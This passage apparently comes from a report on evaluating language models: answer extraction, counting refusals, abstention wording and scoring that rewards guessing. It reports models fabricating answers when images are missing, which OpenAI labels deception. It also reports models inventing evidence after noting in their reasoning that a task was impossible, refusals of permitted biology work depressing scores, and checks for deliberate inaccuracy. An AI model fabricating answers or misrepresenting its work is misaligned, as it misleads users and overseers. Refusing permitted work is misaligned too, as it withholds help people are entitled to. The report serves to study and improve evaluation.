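Reading the written reply avoids that problem but adds other errors. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic and human readings of replies from small models of one to eight billion parameters. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with human readers, first-token probabilities scored 86.4, a set of 18 patterns scored 92.5 and an extraction model scored 95.3. The human readers' agreement with one another was 98.5.

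Pattern matching mostly fails by missing an answer in the reply, while extraction models can also supply an answer the reply doesn't contain. Molfese and colleagues found that these models sometimes invented a letter, or solved the question themselves and returned their own solution. The second error can cause a reply with no answer to be marked correct. To prevent this, the extraction prompt in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) tells the model not to solve the question and to return "NO_ANSWER" when the reply contains no clear choice.

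An extraction model may also need training for the task. On the 2024 survey replies, simple string matching was 55% accurate, and Mistral-7b without this training was only 35% accurate. The model reached 99% after Wang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 labelled replies.

Carefully written patterns can extract an answer from almost every reply. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) extracted letters from 345,600 replies to MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Its two main patterns matched 94.1% of them, and a fallback for replies whose first line was a lone letter matched another 4.3%. The remaining 1.5%, at most 4.2% for any one model, had no extractable option and were counted as wrong. The researchers had first used a model as judge on these questions, but switched to patterns after a human check showed that the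 judge gave credit too easily.

A narrower set of patterns can penalise one developer's models. In *ABCD*, the first pattern, which looks for the words "answer is", matched over 95% of outputs for most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. A harness that used only that pattern would have marked a fifth or more of the DeepSeek outputs wrong, regardless of the answers they contained. The study used further patterns to recover answers and chose one at random if a model had produced none, so with ten options a blank earns a tenth of a mark on average.

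Harnesses now often combine patterns with a model to extract answers. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), each multiple-choice reply goes through five patterns and then to GPT-4o mini, and the harness uses the pattern's result only if the model returns no answer. *SLMJury* (2026) uses patterns alone and searches for the letter from the end of the reply, so that a final choice overrides earlier deliberation. For mathematics questions, its last resort is to take the last number in the text, which could come from a closing caveat.

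Testers can correct extraction errors later if they have kept the replies. *SEPAL* (2026), which presents a method for combining models, initially used a rule for yes/no questions that missed answers with a label, such as "A: Yes". The researchers corrected the rule and rescored every affected saved output without rerunning the models. Their result files also record which version of the extraction code produced each score.

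### Four ways to count a refusal

Once a harness has identified a refusal or a blank answer, the tester can count it as wrong, leave it out, retry the question or count it as correct. Counting it as correct here means crediting the model with knowing the answer, unlike in a safety test, where refusing is the desired behaviour.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 20, and gets 60 of the other 80 right. If the tester passes the 20 refused questions to a second model, the second model gets 12 right. In the table, N is the number of questions, R the number of refusals, C the number of correct answers without a retry, and K the number of correct answers from retries.

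| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | C / N | 60% |
| Retried | (C + K) / N | 72% |
| Left out | C / (N − R) | 75% |
| Correct | (C + R) / N | 80% |

The gap between the lowest and highest scores always equals the refusal rate, here 20 points. The choice of rule can also change a ranking. A rival model that answers everything and gets 68 right would beat this model if refusals count as wrong, but lose to it under the other three rules.

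Leaving refusals out biases the estimate of what the model would have scored on the full set of questions, unless the refused questions are as easy for it as the rest. Refused questions are seldom a random sample. LatchBio, which builds biology benchmarks, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on topics such as antimicrobial resistance and viral escape, but seldom refused to write normalisation functions.

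Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a score. Vals AI, an independent testing company, let older Claude models take over when Fable 5.1 refused. On SRE Bench, the older models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks solved) with this help and 10.69% (28 tasks) with every assisted task counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 41.8%, and counting all 195 assisted tasks as successes would give 85.1%. The same runs could thus produce scores from about 11% to 85%, depending on how assisted tasks are counted. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the older models helped with only 23 of 267 tasks, the reported scores were closer, at 85.02% and 79.03%.

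Testers had already faced the problem in June 2026 with the previous version, Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for topics including biology and cybersecurity. Testers then handled the flagged prompts differently:

- Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, included the replies of the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, in a single blended score. About 8% of the tasks in its main index involved a fallback.
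- Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback replies and another with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, which took it from second place to 94th.
- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone separately from the full set. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

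Judging by the two GPQA scores, Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the higher one. Refusals must have made up at least 37.6% of the test, so Fable 5 would have scored at least 89% with them left out. The lower score therefore does not mean that it knew little science. On Vals AI's overall index, the same scoring choice moved the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The rule that best matches real use depends on the product. Anthropic's own apps automatically switched flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, so the fallback score was closer to what people using those apps would get. A flagged prompt sent through the developer interface produced a refusal unless the developer had turned on the fallback, so counting refusals as wrong was more realistic for developers who had not.

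All four rules require the tester to identify refusals reliably. Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so a harness that read only the answer text would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Keyword-based refusal detectors can also mislead, and one reversed findings in Gringras (2026). The harness can affect the refusal rate itself. On one biology benchmark, LatchBio measured a refusal rate of 49.3% for Fable 5.1 in one harness and 16.8% in another.

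### Refusals in dangerous-capability tests

Before releasing a model, laboratories test whether it could help someone carry out a serious attack. Models often refuse in these tests because developers train them to decline such requests. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, a model with dangerous knowledge can look harmless.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore reports two scores on its tests of laboratory skills in biology. For the second, OpenAI identifies refusals with automatic detectors, which it calls probes, and counts the refusals as successes to obtain a conservative upper bound. It compares the results with thresholds based on human experts' performance. The middle column below is calculated from the two published scores, assuming refused questions earned no credit in the first.

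| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changes the verdict on only one test. Astra exceeds the thresholds for virology and TroubleshootingBench even when refusals are counted as wrong, and stays below the ProtocolQA threshold even when they are all counted as correct. On tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), Astra exceeds the threshold only when refusals are counted as correct. The two scores differ by 26.67 points, or 16 of the 60 questions. OpenAI also applies the adjustment to "safe completions", which are replies that address a request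 without fully answering it.

The adjusted score is an upper bound only for that run. The bound could fail if the probes missed some refusals, since those would still count as wrong. OpenAI also warns that better prompting or further training could draw out abilities that its tests did not show.

The adjustment also makes scores harder to compare between models, because it counts refusals as successes, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

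Testers may follow different rules even within one document. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for the same system card, left out the questions Astra refused to answer and reported a score of 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test.

Another approach is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to assist without the usual refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, describes some biology tests as prone to "refusal-based underperformance". Anthropic reports scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot for several of these tests, but it used the final model for its automated tests of whether the model could help develop novel weapons.

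A helpful-only version gives testers answers to score, so they don't have to assume that the model would have answered correctly every time it refused. But it may differ from the released model in other ways. Anthropic's snapshot came from earlier in training and still refused a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic also says that some flaws its expert testers noticed, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

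In tests for its higher, "Critical" threshold, OpenAI used helpful-only versions of Astra, which did not always outscore the standard model. When predicting how well coronaviruses would enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the standard model 0.42. When predicting how mutations would affect a human protein, it scored 0.35 and the standard model 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher result in each case.

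Developers can also check transcripts for refusals that a score would hide. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the passage describing this check.

### Why these scores do not describe deployed behaviour

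Setting refusals aside and forcing an answer are both sound when the aim is to measure capability, because someone determined to misuse the model may get past its refusals by rewording the request. Overestimating the model's ability may lead to unnecessary precautions, but underestimating it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

The same adjustment leaves out behaviour that users would encounter. In OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, the unadjusted score corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, with about 16 refusals or incomplete replies. The adjusted score of 90% doesn't show how often the model helped or declined. A helpful-only score has the same limitation because it comes from a version of the model that the public cannot use.

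A developer can report capability and behaviour separately. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained model refused to take part. The first result is evidence about capability, and the second is evidence about how the released model behaves, at least under that test's prompts.

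Testing the released product with its safeguards on comes closer to real use, but the results can quickly go out of date. In August 2026, two months after Claude Fable 5's release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Refusal counts from June would have overstated how often people met a fallback in September, even though the product's name hadn't changed.

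## Instructions that force or permit an answer

Suppose a user asks how many lines a chart contains and ends the prompt with "Only output an integer", but forgets to attach the chart. No integer can express that the chart is missing, so the model must either make up a number or break the format to point out the problem. Every instruction that forces an answer creates this conflict when the question has no answer or the model doesn't know it. Under a scoring rule like Inspect's, pointing out the problem scores no higher than a wrong answer.

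A prompt can also let the model decline to answer, for example by including an "Unknown" option or permitting the reply "I don't know". This removes the conflict, but the model may then decline questions it could have answered.

### Questions about missing images

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, reports a test of the conflict. OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, removed every image and recorded how often the model attempted an answer anyway. It counts such attempts as deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the version that reasons before replying, at first appeared more likely than earlier models to make up answers. OpenAI then found that strict output requirements in some prompts explained part of the increase, and it reported results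 for strict and lenient requirements separately. The table gives the deception rate on each test.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing images, strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing images, lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception in ChatGPT | 11.8% | 5.4% |
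| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Strict requirements raised GPT-5.2's rate by almost 35 points and left GPT-5.1's almost unchanged. OpenAI attributes the increase to GPT-5.2 prioritizing the instruction over abstaining. This explains only part of the difference between the models, because GPT-5.2 also did about 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements. OpenAI does not state whether the strict and lenient sets contain the same questions, so differences between the questions may also have contributed.

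GPT-5.2 appeared more deceptive than GPT-5.1 on the missing-image test, but less deceptive on real traffic. OpenAI ran monitors over large samples of traffic from a pre-release trial. They read the model's reasoning and looked for behaviour such as lying about tool results, inventing citations, or giving a final answer with more confidence than the reasoning supported. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was deceptive about a fifth as often as GPT-5.1.

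Both results can be correct if requests like those in the test are rare. If the monitors caught every invented answer, requests on which GPT-5.2 deceives 88.8% of the time could have made up at most 1.8% of the traffic (1.6 / 88.8), even if they caused all of the deception there. The two measures also differ, because the missing-image test counts any attempt at an answer, while the monitors look for a mismatch between the reasoning and the reply. A model that mistakenly reasons as if it had seen the image would fail the test, but a monitor might not flag it.

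In the coding result, the label "deception" covers behaviour that is arguably not deceptive. When a task did not match the code it was supposed to change, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this unintended but arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success.

The strict missing-image score is still useful to some developers. A developer whose software reads a bare number from each reply needs an instruction much like OpenAI's and will sometimes send a request with a file missing. For that developer, 88.8% is probably a better guide than 1.6%.

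OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) does not include the missing-image test among its safety evaluations. OpenAI took de-identified conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and automatically labelled the replies for several kinds of deception. This is closer to ordinary use, but a conflict that seldom occurs in traffic would barely affect the average. The card does report one weakness with missing information, which is that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 on a test built from health conversations.

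### Requests for evidence that does not exist

A request for a list can force an answer without any rule about format. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) gave GPT-5 a letter of political advice from the year 659 and told it to produce evidence that the letter advocates bicameralism, a two-chamber legislature. The letter contains no such evidence. Some prompts asked for 1 to 10 items and others for 0 to 10. Half of each kind also included the sentence "Or, you can say: 'There is no evidence for that!'" The researchers ran each version 50 times and counted the items.

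| Items requested | Mean without the extra sentence | Mean with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |

With the extra sentence, 99 of 100 runs returned no items, despite the instruction to give at least one. The remaining run returned eight.

The second row is more surprising because the model could have obeyed the prompt by returning zero items, yet it invented more than five on average. Permission to abstain had little effect when the prompt only implied it by including zero in a range. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh also found that some models recognised in their reasoning that the task was impossible or anachronistic, then supplied evidence anyway. All four leading models they compared showed the problem to some degree.

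The experiment doesn't show that the extra sentence made the model more accurate in general. The sentence not only permits abstention but also states the correct conclusion. The researchers did not test it on a text that contains the requested evidence, which it might have led the model to overlook.

### Questions whose options are all wrong

A multiple-choice question becomes unanswerable if the tester deletes the right option. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral and colleagues (2025) gave models such questions and found that many assistant-tuned models still picked a wrong option. The result does not show whether a model failed to detect that the right answer was missing or lacked the knowledge to answer the original question.

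Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, separated the two explanations. They started with 1,237 ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and dropped 119 that had a faulty key or would still have a defensible answer once the keyed answer was deleted. One dropped question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Deleting the keyed answer, "1:04", leaves "15:60", which is also correct. This filtering lowered the models' apparent error rates by 3 to 7 points, so skipping it would exaggerate the problem.

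Each model first answered the ordinary questions three times. After the deletion, it could pick a remaining option or output "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered four points for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, followed by one of three instructions:

- Maximise score: abstaining is allowed, and the model should choose whatever maximises its expected score.
- If unsure: the model should abstain if it is unsure.
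- If none is correct: the model should abstain if none of the choices is correct.

The last three columns of the table give the percentage of replies that picked a wrong option, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three ordinary runs.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Maximise score | If unsure | If none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
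| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 94.1% | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors, because each model had reliably found the right answer when it was among the options. Larger models made these errors too. Under the most explicit instruction, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10.2% of the questions it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. The models may have been picking the nearest option, as in Ran and colleagues' atmospheric-science problems.

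The instruction to abstain "if unsure" was not reliably better than the scoring rule alone, and for three of the six models it was worse. This is probably because a model can be sure of the correct value and still find that no option matches, so "if unsure" doesn't apply. The instruction to abstain when no option matches helped every model. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the rates by at most 1.5 percentage points.

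Kim and Jung also tried 340 four-option questions from the multi-subject set that Góral and colleagues had used. GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had solved, more than three times its rate in mathematics. The two sets differ in size and number of options as well as subject, so this doesn't show that abstaining is easier in mathematics. Most of the models ran at low reasoning settings, and Kim and Jung did not test whether more reasoning would have helped.

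### Unanswerable questions and a system prompt that invites abstention

Evidence on reasoning comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They combined 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, together with answerable ones for comparison. The questions fall into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
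- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the supplied context lacks a necessary fact
- the user's intention is unclear

For three of the datasets, the researchers took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. The test counts "I don't know", a clarifying question, a correction of the premise or a clear caveat as abstention. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

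Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives averages for six of them. Two of the six were tuned for step-by-step reasoning, and each is listed directly below the model it was built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
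| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy in both pairs but cut abstention by an average of 24 points. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. All of these models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

Answer options can draw out a guess, as in one question about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall. The context giving the ladder's length and the speed of its base had been deleted. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing, then tried several lengths, checked whether any led to one of the four options, and answered B. Kirichenko and colleagues found more widely that doubt expressed in the reasoning was missing from the final answer. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy, while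 its abstention stayed level or fell.

The harness may have caused part of the drop for s1.1. The researchers stopped the model's reasoning by adding the words "Final Answer:" and letting it continue from there. Those words cue an answer rather than a question or a caveat. Qwen2.5 replied under its ordinary chat template. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the drop to training, and the large fall for the DeepSeek model supports that explanation, but the s1.1 comparison changes both the training and the prompt format.

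Kirichenko and colleagues tested a system prompt that invites abstention. It instructs the model not to guess when the evidence is insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. For multiple-choice questions, it instructs the model to choose an option only if the question is well specified and contains enough information. The prompt raised abstention for both standard and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). The paper shows these gains in a chart but doesn't give exact figures. The researchers regard the prompt as a practical aid that doesn't fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty.

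The gain also comes from a prompt that describes several of the situations in the test. A general instruction to be careful might have less effect, just as "if unsure" had less effect than "if none is correct" in Kim and Jung's experiment.

### When an "Unknown" option costs correct answers

Allowing a model to say it doesn't know can worsen its results on questions that do have answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, using two sets of logic problems, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model decides whether the conclusion is true or false. They chose 500 problems from each set, all with a definite answer, and ran them with and without a third option, "Unknown".

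The table also applies the correction for chance from earlier in the report. With two options, the corrected score is 2p − 1, where p is the raw accuracy.

| Model and test | Right, true/false only | The same, corrected for chance | Right, "Unknown" offered | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
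| GPT-5.4 nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 22.2% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points when models could answer "Unknown". Ling and colleagues call this "abstention inflation" and argue that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining instead of expressing real uncertainty.

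Much of the fall in accuracy may be due to the models guessing less. In every row, accuracy with "Unknown" on offer is within four points of the chance-corrected accuracy without it (the corrected column), which is about what we would expect if the models had only stopped guessing. Errors also fell, from about 21% of all questions to 6%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 79% to 91%.

Some of the lost answers were not guesses, however. Ling and colleagues took the questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again with only "True" and "False" available. The models got 66.1% right, when coin-tossing would have given 50%. If a model either knows an answer or tosses a coin, and α is the share it knows, then

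P(right when forced) = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2 × 0.661 − 1 ≈ 32%

By this estimate, models knew the answer to about a third of the questions they declined. Ling and colleagues call the figure a strict lower bound, but it assumes that a model either fully knows an answer or doesn't know it at all. A model that only leaned towards the right answer would also score above chance, and the formula would count part of that advantage as full knowledge.

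The estimate ranges from about 5% to 67% across models and tests. It is lowest for GPT-5.4 nano on FLD, which had the highest abstention rate, at 69.4%. When forced to answer the questions it had marked "Unknown", the model got only 52.5% right. Ling and colleagues present its abstention rate as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, but the model lost few correct answers by abstaining, other than lucky guesses.

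In further tests, the presence of a third option mattered more than its wording. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" worked about as well as "Unknown", and so did the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option to a different position made little difference.

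The meaning of "Unknown" in these tests complicates the result. FLD and FOLIO were designed with three labels, and "Unknown" is correct when the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that chooses it may be making a mistaken claim about the logic instead of admitting ignorance. This would fit the models' own explanations, which attributed the answer to the problem itself being unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. It would also help explain why a random word works, because a model that has failed to prove either "True" or "False" would use whatever label is left.

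The effect almost disappeared on ordinary questions with four options. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth choice on samples from four tests, including MMLU and a medical licensing exam, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. Models chose the new option on at most 7.4% of questions in any test. Relabelling the true/false problems with letters did not protect accuracy in the same way, so the lettered layout is not the reason.

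Model size and training also affect how often a model chooses "Unknown". In Google's Gemma 4 family, the two smaller chat-tuned models chose it more often than their base models did, but the gap largely closed in the two bigger ones. Results from small models may therefore overstate the drawback of offering "Unknown" to a large one.

### Whether any wording is neutral

None of these experiments found a neutral wording. GPT-5 listed imaginary evidence when the prompt didn't mention abstention. Explicitly allowing abstention shifts behaviour in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the situation the instruction describes. Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate differed by more than 23 points between "if unsure" and "if none is correct", although both instructions sound fair.

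A test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to show whether a wording helps a model tell them apart or only makes it abstain more on both. A model that always abstained would be useless, yet it would get a perfect score on OpenAI's missing-image test and on Kim and Jung's questions without a right option. Ling and colleagues ran 600 additional logic problems for which "Unknown" was the correct label, and the models chose it on 85.1% of them, compared with 34.5% of the problems that had a definite answer. The 50-point difference shows that the option let models distinguish the two kinds of problem in their answers, though it also led them to abstain on some problems they would otherwise have answered correctly.

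Every wording makes the model more or less likely to answer, so the best wording for predicting deployed behaviour is the one the deployed model will receive. For a chat product, that is usually the product's own system prompt, with no instruction about the answer's format. For software that accepts only an integer, it is the strict instruction, tested on some cases with missing inputs.

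## Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Testers can remove this advantage by deducting points for wrong answers. A model may answer differently if the prompt states this rule, and developers who train or choose models by the resulting scores may end up with models that guess less.

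### Why a guess always pays

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading,

expected score from answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score from abstaining = 0

When a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. If the question asks for a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about three points and gives about 997 wrong answers, while a model that always says it doesn't know scores zero.

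Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove the general case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The proof assumes that every reply earns zero or one, that abstentions always earn zero, and that at least one of a finite set of replies would earn the point. The model may not know which reply that is, but the replies' chances of earning the point must add up to at least one, so some reply has a chance above zero and therefore a higher expected score than any abstention.

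The proof applies to any model, including one that can search the web. It identifies the strategy that maximises the score but doesn't show that real models follow it.

### Setting a confidence threshold with a penalty

If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p)L

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and an abstention scores 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when p > L / (1 + L). To ensure that answering raises the expected score only when p is above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L = t / (1 − t), because L / (1 + L) then equals t.

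With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. On average, a model that is 50% sure loses one point by answering, one that is 75% sure breaks even, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points.

The earlier example of 100 four-option questions shows how the penalty changes which strategy scores higher. The forced run had 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the run with abstention had 60 right answers and 40 blanks.

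| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Forced to answer | Free to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer makes blind guessing neutral on a four-option test. This is equivalent to the correction for chance described earlier, which in effect deducts 1/(N − 1) points for each wrong answer on an N-option test. The correction therefore does not discourage guessing. A model that can rule out one of four options still gains a ninth of a point on average by picking one of the other three.

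Testers can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving one point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then averages p points by answering, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when p exceeds t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues used this version in their main experiment. Their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the penalty under negative marking at t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint, since its own formula gives 3.

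### How the major benchmarks grade

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025.

| How the benchmark grades | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| A model checks the answer against a reference | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
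| Multiple choice or a check against a reference | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| A program checks whether the reply follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests | SWE-bench | None |
| A model applies a ten-point scale | WildBench | Partial |

WildBench uses real conversations with users, but its scoring scale can still favour made-up answers. A fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4.

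Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but calibration does not measure whether the model withholds doubtful answers. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the result does not describe benchmarks in general. HELM, the Stanford harness, also includes a test of social bias where "unknown" is often the correct answer. But that test is not on HELM's main leaderboard, and answering "I don't know" does not raise a model's rank there.

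### Stating the rule in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing benchmarks. The prompt would state the penalty for a wrong answer and how confident the model should be before answering. They call this an open rubric, as opposed to a closed rubric, in which the model sees only the question. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the open rubric includes an instruction to make a best guess.

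The preprint proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt because no single penalty suits every use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the prompt does not state a penalty, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses may each suit some users, and a tester has no agreed basis for preferring either. The preprint compares its proposal to exams that tell students about deductions, such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

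"Why Language Models Hallucinate" favours changing established benchmarks over creating more hallucination tests, because a model that did well on a separate hallucination test could still score worse on most of the benchmarks that developers publicise.

Kalai and colleagues showed how much the instruction can matter by running two small OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to guess.

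| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt also asks for guesses, GPT-5-mini is more accurate. Its accuracy rises by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers is right. A tester who reported only accuracy would rank the two models differently depending on one line in the prompt, and would miss the much larger change in GPT-5-mini's errors.

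The main experiment, run in February 2026, gave the same questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The readme for the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. Each model answered with no scoring rule stated and with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

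The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. The harness kept the first answer if they did and recorded "I don't know" if they didn't. The table gives the average score per question, with abstentions scored as zero.

| Model | Not stated, no penalty | Not stated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
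|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
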